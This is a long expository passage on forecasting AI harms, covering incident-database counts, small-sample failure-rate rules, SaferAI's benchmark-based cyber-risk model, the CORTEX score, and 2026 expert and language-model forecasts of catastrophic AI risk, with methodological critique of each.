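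The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has a very broad category of hazards. In mid-September 2026, it listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards. Recent hazards included a warning by China's minister of state security about foreign spies and a United Nations official's call for regulation. Two separate entries for 12 September were about heads of AI companies calling for slower development.

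The OECD's method has also changed. Until November 2024, according to OECD's *Event Registry data*, the monitor used a smaller model trained on 766 sentences about AI incidents and 996 similar sentences about other things. The OECD is now reclassifying older cases with its newer method, so the counts for past years can change.

### What a rising count can mean

A raw incident count depends on use, harm per use, and the reporting rate, so it can triple even if the system is no more dangerous. For example, use could double while the reporting rate rises by 50 percent (2 × 1.5 = 3). If the forecaster knows only that use doubled, the remaining factor of 1.5 could come from more harm per use, more reporting, or both.

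Small improvements in reporting can greatly increase the number of recorded incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters: someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and the report then has to reach the database and be accepted as within scope. If half of the cases pass each filter, 1 in 64 harms ends up in the database. If 55 percent pass each filter the next year, the count rises by 77 percent with no change in the harms. Some harms are also more likely to pass the filters than others. A chatbot's shocking reply that spreads on social media is likely to be included, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain neighbourhoods in a non-English-speaking country is not.

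California requires companies to report collisions involving their self-driving cars, so the state's records can be used to check the AI Incident Database. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the database with the collisions reported to the state between January 2019 and February 2025. The correlation was 0.12. Shifting the series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The test is somewhat harsh, since the database's series included crashes of Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California, and minor collisions that must be reported to the state are unlikely to make the news. Even so, a forecaster who had only the database would have learned almost nothing about when collisions rose or fell.

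Comparing incidents with other news about AI removes some of the effect of media attention. At a conference in January 2026, OECD (2026) reported that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of all the AI events it detected. By September, the OECD was reporting on its monitor's website that the share had fallen. This share is still not a rate of harm, because it would fall if news about AI companies' finances doubled, even if AI systems became no safer. The mix of incidents can also shift with attention. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) finds that some of 14 themes are gaining coverage relative to others.

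Surveys have a known denominator, the number of people or organisations asked. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives results from a survey of businesses in which 8 percent of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, the yearly count in the AI Incident Database rose by 55 percent, from 233 to 362. Both results can be right because affected organisations reported more incidents each, and the share of them with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. For estimating the probability that a company will have at least one incident in a year, 8 percent is a better starting point than any database count, although it depends on what managers notice and admit.

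### Projections to 2030

At a hackathon on AI forecasting, a team projected that the number of incidents recorded each year would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. They used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, in which the expected number of incidents grows by a constant factor each year. They let the factor change in 2021, when the AI Incident Database began to grow faster, and gave recent years more weight. They ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to get a range.

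Over five years, a 6- to 11-fold rise means growth of 43 to 62 percent a year. The 55 percent rise from 2024 to 2025 falls within that range but is weak support for the projection, because the team already had data for part of 2025. Starting from the 2025 count, the projection implies about 520 to 585 incidents in 2026. Records were added at a rate of 436 a year from February to April (109 in three months), but many of them describe incidents from earlier years. Stanford HAI notes that the database's totals for past years also keep changing. Anyone scoring such a forecast therefore needs to know which date's count to use.

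The team also tested the method on past years, using only earlier data to predict 2022, 2023 and 2024. It didn't always beat a simple extension of the recent average, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. A model that assumes exponential growth will do well in a surge, so the 2024 result is weak evidence of how the method would do if growth slowed.

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) uses the OECD's monthly counts of incidents and hazards from January 2018 to October 2024. The counts rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024. The paper extends the series with exponential smoothing, which gives recent months more weight than older ones, to produce three scenarios for 2030. The monthly count is more than 2,500 in the worst scenario and about 1,000 in the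 middle one. In the best scenario, it falls after 2025 and may end up below its 2024 level.

Cebrian and colleagues associate the scenarios with unchecked adoption, moderate regulation and strong oversight. But exponential smoothing uses only past counts, so it provides no evidence that regulation would produce the lower numbers.

We can't yet tell from later counts which scenario is closest. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326, but these figures leave out hazards and come from the monitor's new method. In its description of that method, the OECD gives the number of incidents and hazards as around 10 a day in one passage and 30 a day in another, or about 300 and 900 a month. The higher figure is close to the middle scenario for 2030, while the lower one is below the late-2023 level.

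A narrower forecast can at least be scored cleanly. In *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), the drug company Roche asked forecasters on the public site Good Judgment Open how many healthcare cases the OECD's monitor would show for February to May 2026. The question specified the website, the filter to use and when to read the chart. There were 59 cases in the same months of 2024 and 103 in 2025, and another rise of the same proportion would have given 180. At one point while the question was open, the crowd put 72.5 percent on 105 to 134 cases and only 2 percent on 165 or more.

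All of these projections are about entries in a database. They can help a regulator decide how many people to hire to read reports, but they can't be converted into the probability that a particular system will cause harm, because none includes an estimate of how much people will use AI.

### Estimating rates from incomplete records

Mandatory reporting would help, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that under the EU AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine or publish them. California's law covers only a few developers and doesn't require public disclosure either. Two proposals from 2026 therefore aim to make better use of information that is already public.

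Abraham and colleagues suggest that expert panels combine incident records with their knowledge of the industry, as public health agencies do with incomplete case counts. The panel would assign each kind of incident to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", rather than state a rate. To illustrate, the researchers read the self-driving reports, set aside the Tesla cases and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the first involving its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They reasoned that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in the number of incidents mostly follow changes in the miles driven.

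This reading is plausible, but the researchers made it themselves with hindsight, so it doesn't show that an independent panel would agree. It also assumes that the cars didn't get worse, which is what a forecaster most needs to check. Classifying their second example, deepfakes, also depends heavily on judgement. The six-phase rules classed the period since March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated", meaning that controls are containing the harm, but the researchers preferred "endemic and unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level.

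Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately, with the best available of four methods:

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | Mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | User numbers multiplied by a survey result |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | No usable data are public |
| 4 | Abstain | Experts can't agree, or the range exceeds a factor of 100 |

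The final answer is only as certain as the weaker of the two estimates. The count in an incident database is mainly useful as a lower limit on the true number of harms.

Their main example of the second tier is the case mentioned earlier, chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to all chatbots gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's test results for successive models, they estimated that 60 percent of responses were bad until July 2025, then 20 percent, and 8 percent from October. The number of conversations with bad responses therefore rose from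 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while their share of all such conversations fell from 60 to 33 percent.

Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve over the same period, while the estimated rate fell. The estimated fall comes entirely from OpenAI's test results, because the numbers of users and conversations cancel when harm is divided by use. If other companies' chatbots improved less than ChatGPT, the true fall was smaller. Allowing for errors of a factor of two in each estimate of harm and 1.5 in each estimate of use, the researchers put the probability that use was rising while the rate fell at 59 percent, that the changes were too small to classify at 32 percent, and that the rate was rising at 10 percent.

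Trends are easier to estimate than base rates. If a database captures 1 in 50 harms in each of two years, the ratio between the years is still correct, but a rate calculated directly from the records is 50 times too low. This is one reason the researchers classify trends and abstain when they can't estimate even those, as they did for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, where attackers don't disclose how often they try.

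Abstaining avoids giving a precise number that nobody can defend, but it can hide useful information. Suppose experts put a yearly failure rate between 0.01 and 2 percent, a factor of 200, and the scheme gives no estimate. From that range, a hospital that tolerates at most one failure in a million knows enough to reject the system, although one that tolerates 0.5 percent does not know enough to accept it. The range should be published even when a single number would be misleading. The same difficulty is far greater for catastrophes, where experts have no outcomes on which to base their estimates.

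### When no failure has occurred

Unlike incident databases, developers often know exactly how many times a system was tested, but have no failures to count. Dividing zero failures by 1,000 trials gives a failure rate of zero, which is not a credible estimate. There are three common alternatives.

If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, the *rule of three* puts an upper limit of about 3/*n* on its failure rate, or 0.3 percent for 1,000 trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A system with a higher failure rate than that would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing all the trials.

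*Laplace's rule*, the formula from the coin example, gives a single estimate of (failures + 1)/(*n* + 2). It again treats all rates as equally likely at the start. Here the estimate is 1/1,002, or 0.1 percent. *Jeffreys smoothing* adds half a failure and half a success instead of one of each, which gives very low and very high rates more weight at the start. Its estimate is 0.5/1,001, or 0.05 percent.

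| Rule | Result for 0 failures in 1,000 trials | Failures per day at 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | at most 0.3% (95% confidence) | up to 300 |
| Laplace | 0.1% | 100 |
| Jeffreys | 0.05% | 50 |

The numbers differ mostly because some are single estimates of the failure rate and others are upper limits on it. Laplace's starting assumption also gives a 95 percent upper limit of 0.3 percent, the same as the rule of three, while Jeffreys' gives 0.19 percent. A single estimate suits a forecaster who needs an expected number of failures, and an upper limit suits one who has to show that a system is safe enough. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

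None of these rules uses knowledge about similar systems, and that knowledge can matter more than the choice of rule. If comparable systems failed once in 10,000 uses, and the forecaster treats those uses as earlier trials of the new system, the estimate is 1/11,000, or 0.009 percent. This is about an eleventh of Laplace's estimate and less than a fifth of Jeffreys'.

The probability given by Laplace's rule can also depend on what the forecaster counts as a trial. Suppose an AI system has run for one year without an incident. Treating the year as a single trial gives a 33 percent probability of an incident next year, while treating it as twelve monthly trials gives 48 percent. The difference shrinks as the record gets longer, but new AI systems have short records.

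All three rules assume that future use will resemble the trials, but this can fail in several ways. If the developer ran 50 test situations 20 times each and the system nearly always behaves the same way in the same situation, there were closer to 50 independent trials than 1,000, and the rule of three gives about 6 percent instead of 0.3 percent. If users later connect the system to new tools, or attackers look for its weak points, the trials may be almost no guide to the new failure rate. Developers can reduce this problem by measuring misbehaviour on real conversations.

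The rules also assume that someone would have noticed a failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38 percent of the incidents, so a test that relied on the monitors alone would have missed those. The problem is much worse with public records. If 1 harm in 100 reaches a database, a million uses without a recorded incident are only as informative as 10,000 closely watched ones, and the upper limit on the rate of harm is 0.03 percent instead of 0.0003 percent. Abraham and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had no self-driving car incidents in 54 percent of the months they compared, yet companies reported at least one collision to California in every one of those months.

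### Which cases to compare

Even with perfect records, the base rate depends on the comparison group. The chatbot estimates for 2025 give one bad response in every three conversations about suicide or self-harm. The same responses amount to roughly one for every 2,000 people who used a chatbot in a given week. A company launching a crisis-support chatbot should start from the first rate, and a company launching a general assistant from the second, unless it expects its users to differ from the average.

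A narrower group resembles the new system more closely but contains fewer cases. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for chatbots that play characters, because most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers and such chatbots are popular with them. But a forecaster who keeps narrowing the group will end up with three or four cases and an estimate that depends mainly on the smoothing rule. If three earlier versions of a product had no incidents, for example, Laplace's rule gives a 20 percent chance of an incident in the next one and Jeffreys' gives 12.5 percent. It is safer to calculate the rate for both a narrow and a broad group and report both if they disagree.

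The score and the base rate have to come from the same group. Suppose 0.5 percent of all AI products cause a serious incident in a year, compared with 5 percent of products that act independently, such as coding agents. A new coding agent scores two standard deviations above the average AI product, mostly because it acts independently, but is average among agents. If each standard deviation multiplies the odds of an incident by 4, the agent's estimated risk is 7 percent using the base rate and score for all products, and 5 percent using those for agents. A forecaster who combined the agents' base rate with the score for all products would get 46 percent, because they would be counting the system's independence twice.

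## Expert estimates and risk scores that no outcome has yet tested

When forecasters can't calculate a rate from records, they can ask experts to estimate it. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has done this for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its method uses results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, to estimate yearly harm in dollars. Nobody has measured how benchmark results relate to harm, so the experts have to estimate that relationship as well.

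### From benchmark tasks to yearly harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, work in six steps. They first choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Second, they model the harm in each scenario as a product of four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

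Third, they estimate each factor for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, using case studies, industry and police data, and an expert's review. Fourth, they choose Cybench and BountyBench as indicators, two benchmarks with 40 computer security tasks each, and rank the tasks by difficulty. Fifth, experts estimate what each factor would be if attackers had unrestricted use of a model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them to get a distribution of yearly harm.

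Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. Now suppose AI increases the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20 percent each, raises the success rate to 7 percent, and increases the damage per success by 10 percent. Expected harm more than doubles, to about $22 million a year, although no single factor grew by more than 40 percent.

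For each draw, the computer takes all the factors from one randomly chosen expert, because someone who expects AI to help attackers in one respect will probably expect it to help in others. If one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors and another thinks it changes nothing, their totals are 16 times and 1 times the baseline, for an average of 8.5 times. Mixing the two experts' factors at random would give an average of about 5 times.

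SaferAI had piloted the fifth step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about only one step of one attack scenario. The experts estimated the probability that a criminal group that had completed the earlier steps would succeed in creating and deploying malware. They considered five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty, measured by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, they had 15 minutes to read the material, give a probability, discuss it in a group and revise it.

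Only seven of the 20 experts invited to the panel finished. Eleven accepted, but two of those couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour. Two of the seven had misunderstood the question, so the researchers removed their answers.

| Help available to the attackers | Estimated probability of success |
|---|---|
| No language model | 25% |
| The models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 | 30–35% |
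| A model that solves the whole benchmark | 40–65% |

The 25 percent success rate was an estimate by professional forecasters in another study, not a measurement, and the researchers gave it to the experts as a starting point. If the true rate is 5 percent, the pilot doesn't show whether a model that raised 25 percent to 35 would raise 5 percent by the same ten points, to 15, or in the same proportion, to 7.

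Much of the uncertainty about the strongest models came from a split between two discussion groups. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them greatly. The other thought that benchmark tasks are tidy and isolated, while real attacks involve many connected problems. Each group heard mainly its own argument, and with so few participants, the split may have depended on who was in which group. One expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75 to 30 percent after the discussion. Some participants also felt drawn to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

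The pilot therefore provides little evidence about the true probability of success, but it did identify a question that researchers can study. An experiment comparing people's success at realistic tasks with and without a model would provide direct evidence about which group was right.

### Nine scenarios and a substitute panel

The full cyber model has nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, ransomware attacks on small businesses. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each gave 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors with five benchmark tasks for each, and there was a second round after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, instructing it to answer as five different security experts. One human expert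 checked its answers for implausible values.

For the ransomware scenario, which both panels estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15 percent. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. Multiplying the factors compounded these gaps, and the estimated increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger with the human estimates than with the language model's.

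Both panels gave some answers that are hard to defend. The language model sometimes gave lower estimates of the help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said that this AI could solve the easier tasks too. One human expert gave a value one third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having ignored the baseline. The five simulated experts' estimates were closer together than the nine people's, but all five came from the same model, so this is weak evidence of accuracy. Even close agreement between the two panels would only have shown that the language model can stand in for these nine people, whose own accuracy is unknown.

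The AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The decrease is partly because the language model's estimates reflected the possibility that clumsy use of AI could hinder a skilled attacker, and partly because of the widths of the ranges. For quantities, the method calculates the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the baseline range for some factor runs from 0 to 100 and the most likely value is 10, the mean is about 23. If the estimator keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10, and the estimated risk more than halves.

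Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the model to compare and prioritise risks. Even these comparisons need care, because the fall in two scenarios partly reflects how the estimator set its ranges. The model also leaves out improvements in defence and assumes that attackers get past every safeguard, both of which raise the estimates.

### CORTEX, a composite risk score

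A composite score asks for less than SaferAI's method because it doesn't try to estimate a rate. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, score 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities, such as leaks of personal data and discriminatory outcomes. Each group gets a likelihood from 0 to 5, based on how often it appears in the AI Incident Database, and an impact from 0 to 5, based on judgements of severity. The formula multiplies them, divides by the maximum of 25 and bends the result into a severity *U* between 0 and 1:

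*U* = 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact / 25)

The final score adds five ratings of the system and its setting, each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.35 *U* + 0.15 *context* + 0.15 *governance* + 0.10 *technical exposure* + 0.10 *environment* + 0.15 *residual risk*

The researchers chose CORTEX's default weights and ratings themselves, guided by documents such as the EU AI Act, and let organisations substitute their own. For a general-purpose chatbot, the five ratings are 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60, which together add 0.4375 to the score of every vulnerability. Scores therefore range from 0.438, for a group with a likelihood of zero, to 0.770, for one with the maximum likelihood and impact. None of this chatbot's vulnerabilities can fall in the lowest of CORTEX's five tiers, "minimal" (below 0.30), or the highest, "critical" (0.85 and above). Since the five ratings add the same amount to every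 group, the ranking of the 29 groups depends only on likelihood times impact, whatever the weights.

The likelihoods are based on incident counts and share their weaknesses. The counts reflect news coverage as well as harm, and those listed for the 29 groups add up to 624, although the researchers say they sorted more than 1,200 incidents.

Some of the ratings may move the risk score in the wrong direction. The governance rating is higher for systems under stricter oversight, so an organisation with externally audited controls gets a higher risk score than one with none, other things being equal. This makes sense if strict rules are a sign of a dangerous use, but not if the audits prevent harm. Muhammad and colleagues also report that lowering the residual risk rating from 0.60 to 0.55 raised one score by 0.02 to 0.03 in many simulation runs, although by their formula it should have lowered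 the score by 0.0075.

The researchers' simulations redraw the inputs at random from ranges around the chosen values and recalculate the score. For discriminatory outcomes, the score was 0.770, and the simulated scores had a median of 0.769 and a standard deviation of 0.011. The spread is narrow because the researchers assumed narrow ranges. It doesn't show whether systems with higher scores cause more harm, and the researchers don't compare the scores with later incidents. Until someone makes that comparison, a score of 0.77 is best treated as a record of judgements, not as a 77 percent probability.

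### Three panels on catastrophe

In 2026, three large projects published estimates of catastrophic AI risk. Their headline estimates for 2030 range from 0.3 to 21.5 percent, but the projects asked different questions.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study. In this method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. For each of 24 risks, the participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that organisations and governments took no new measures, their average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 risks. The highest average was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12 percent assuming pragmatic, cost-effective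 efforts to reduce the risks.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from a fixed group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 expert members from industry, universities and policy. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and members of the public also take part. The ninth survey wave, in May and June 2026, covered major risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results.

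The same institute runs the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which replaces the panel with four language models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline figure is the unweighted median of their forecasts (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

| Panel | What counts | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, mean of experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, from one type of risk | 21.5% (highest-rated risk) | not asked | not asked |
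| LEAP, median expert | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of the world's people | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, median of four models | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP, median expert | AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | not reported | 62% | not asked |

The LEAP and AIRO definitions of catastrophe require the deaths of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, some 800 times the Delphi study's death threshold. An event can also meet the Delphi definition without killing anyone, by causing a financial loss of $100 billion or the collapse of democracy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of outcomes that include "mass harm that could kill millions", but that estimate also covers the financial and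 political outcomes.

Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can raise a lot, while LEAP and AIRO report medians.

These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. The median LEAP expert gave the smaller event a 62 percent chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16 percent by 2031. The smaller event should be more likely than a Delphi catastrophe, because it has the same financial threshold and a death threshold of 50 instead of a million. Yet the Delphi experts gave 21.5 percent to one risk alone. They may have been thinking of intangible harms, which LEAP's question leaves out, or the Delphi study may have attracted more worried people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned. The Delphi experts also rated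 only the risks they specialised in.

The probabilities of the 18 risks also can't be added up, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps design a biological weapon, for example, fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent. If they mostly described the same few disasters, the chance could be as low as 21.5 percent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the joint probability.

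LEAP and AIRO use nearly the same definition, so the gap between 2 and 6 percent by 2050 looks like a real disagreement. Forecasts from individual language models ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so it would still have been 6 percent if Opus 5's forecast had been 0.1 percent. All four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and are likely to share errors. The institute trusts them because of their record on questions that can be scored, but none of those questions involves a catastrophe of this size.

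### Checking forecasts against other forecasts

Researchers can score forecasters on how well they predict one another when the event in question, such as a catastrophe in 2100, is too far off to check. In *reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, each forecaster scores higher for coming closer to the median forecast of another group. Someone who expects that group to think hard and follow the evidence should do the same, so the method gives people a reason to work on questions that won't be answered in their lifetimes.

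The method can't detect an error that both groups share, and it may give forecasters an incentive to repeat one. Suppose a forecaster has good private reasons to put a risk at 5 percent but knows that a famous report gives 1 percent. If the other group will probably follow the report, the forecaster does best by answering 1 percent. The Bayesian truth serum, described earlier, is meant to remove this incentive, but it can't detect shared errors either.

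Predictions about other people's views are also easy to misread. One of LEAP's early questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked experts what share of LEAP's panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as the probability that the average expert gave to rapid progress. An expert could answer 23 percent because they were sure that 23 percent of panellists would choose "rapid", or because they saw a 23 percent chance that everyone would. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the problem in November 2025.

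### Consistency between related answers

In a consistent set of forecasts, a catastrophe can't be more likely by 2030 than by 2050, and a catastrophe caused by AI can't be more likely than one from any cause. LEAP's median forecasts meet both conditions. Assuming rapid AI progress, for example, the experts' median forecasts are 10 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 15 percent for a catastrophe from any cause.

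Conditional forecasts allow a further check, because an overall probability must lie between the probabilities for the separate scenarios. The median LEAP expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. The overall estimate of 2 percent lies between them.

Comparing forecasts across time periods can reveal unstated assumptions. AIRO's forecasts of 10 September 2026 imply an average yearly risk of an AI catastrophe, given that none has already happened.

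| Period | Implied risk per year |
|---|---|
| The first 12 months | 0.01% |
| From then to the end of 2030 | 0.14% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% |

The yearly risk becomes 14 times as high after the first year. Such an increase is possible because capabilities are growing fast, but it is a strong claim. The language models' estimates may reflect a forecast of that increase, or the models may just have produced a very small number for a short period.

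Strictly, checks like these apply only to a single forecaster's answers. Suppose three experts put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at 1, 2 and 9 percent, and the risk of one from any other cause at 9, 2 and 1 percent. If each expert rules out both happening, their totals are 10, 4 and 10 percent. The median is 2 percent for AI, 2 percent for other causes and 10 percent for the total, so the medians don't add up even though each expert's answers do. Researchers should check the individual answers before concluding that a panel has contradicted itself.

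Consistency is also a weak test. A forecaster who multiplied or divided every small probability by ten would usually still pass. Passing rules out some careless answers, but it doesn't show that the forecaster knows anything about AI.

### Near-term questions that should change minds

A forecaster can connect a distant catastrophe to something that will be known soon. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent and the chance that AI reaches some worrying milestone by 2030 at 20 percent. If reaching it would raise their estimate to 26 percent, then missing it must lower the estimate to 6 percent, because the two possibilities have to average out to today's view:

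0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% = 10%

In 2030, others can check whether the milestone was reached and whether the forecaster changed their estimate as promised.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. The concerned group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5 percent of that gap by 2030, or about one percentage point out of 20.

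In September 2026, AIRO's median forecast was that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, would be 176 on 10 March 2027. The estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high when each language model's estimate was based on a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. Anyone will be able to check the forecast of 176 in March, but not the factor of 1.42.

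LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime are also untested. The median expert expects losses reported to the FBI in 2026 to reach $25 billion if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. The FBI's figures will show which forecast was closer. An accurate forecast would be a reason to trust the panel on cybercrime, but a much weaker reason to trust it on the deaths of 800 million people.

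### Are these probabilities good enough for policy?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that a government restricting what people may do needs a justification that those who disagree can examine, especially when the restrictions are costly. A probability can provide that justification only if it has a sound basis, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible bases.

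Estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction rest on personal judgement. No past event is similar enough to provide a frequency like those insurers use, and there is no theory comparable to the physics astronomers use to estimate the risk of an asteroid strike. Narayanan and Kapoor think that these judgements are too varied and too hard to test. They point to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which, as Hadshar describes, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for several months. The experts' 75th percentile forecast was at least 100 times as large as the superforecasters' 25th percentile forecast.

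One reply is that some of these people have excellent records. The Forecasting Research Institute makes a similar case for AIRO, noting that a language model matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that skill with ordinary events doesn't establish skill with very rare ones. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent probability for a class of disasters whose true probability is 0.1 percent. By the rule of three, rejecting that estimate with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 independent questions without a single disaster, and no one has that many resolved questions about disasters on this scale.

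Forecasters can also object that the three kinds of basis overlap, since every base rate depends on a judgement about which cases are comparable, and a risk model can combine judgement with data. SaferAI's cyber model, for example, takes its baseline from records of past attacks and needs experts mainly to estimate the effect of AI. The objection is reasonable for cybercrime, where attacks happen every day, but weak for extinction, because there is no data on the steps that matter most.

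Another defence, made by Murray and colleagues, is that published numerical estimates let experts find out exactly where they disagree, which verbal labels such as "high risk" don't. The pilot partly supports this, since its two groups turned out to disagree about what benchmark tasks show. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this defence, because a number can help researchers find the source of a disagreement without being reliable enough to justify a law. Narayanan himself co-wrote the paper on LEAP with Murphy and colleagues, and much of it concerns things that can be checked within a few years, such as AI's share of electricity use.

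The hardest reply to answer is that governments can't avoid taking a view of the risk. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion loss. Judged by expected losses alone, the rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.2 percent. A government that rejects the rule is acting as though the chance is lower, even if nobody has estimated it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should prefer policies that are worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. That works for cheap measures with other benefits, such as better computer security. It gives less guidance on expensive measures that make sense only if the risk is high, which are the ones people argue about most.

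Narayanan and Kapoor are right, though, about how precise estimates must be to guide policy. If credible estimates of the loss in this example run from 0.01 to 5 percent, neither the estimates nor their median can show whether the rule is worth its cost. Saeri and colleagues come close to this mistake. They note that their averages summarise expert belief and aren't calibrated frequencies, but they also argue that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks, which need an estimate of the actual risk.

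### Belief and plausibility

One proposal is to report two numbers, belief and plausibility, instead of a single probability when the evidence is thin. They come from a theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. *Belief* is the degree to which the evidence supports a claim. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the degree to which the evidence supports the claim's opposite. The gap between them shows how much the evidence leaves undecided.

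Suppose someone has rolled a die thousands of times, and each number came up about equally often. Nobody knows anything about a second die, which may be loaded in any way. Most people would say the probability of a six is 1/6 for both. In Dempster and Shafer's terms, a six on the first die has a belief and a plausibility of 1/6. A six on the second has a belief of 0, because no evidence supports it, and a plausibility of 1, because no evidence counts against it.

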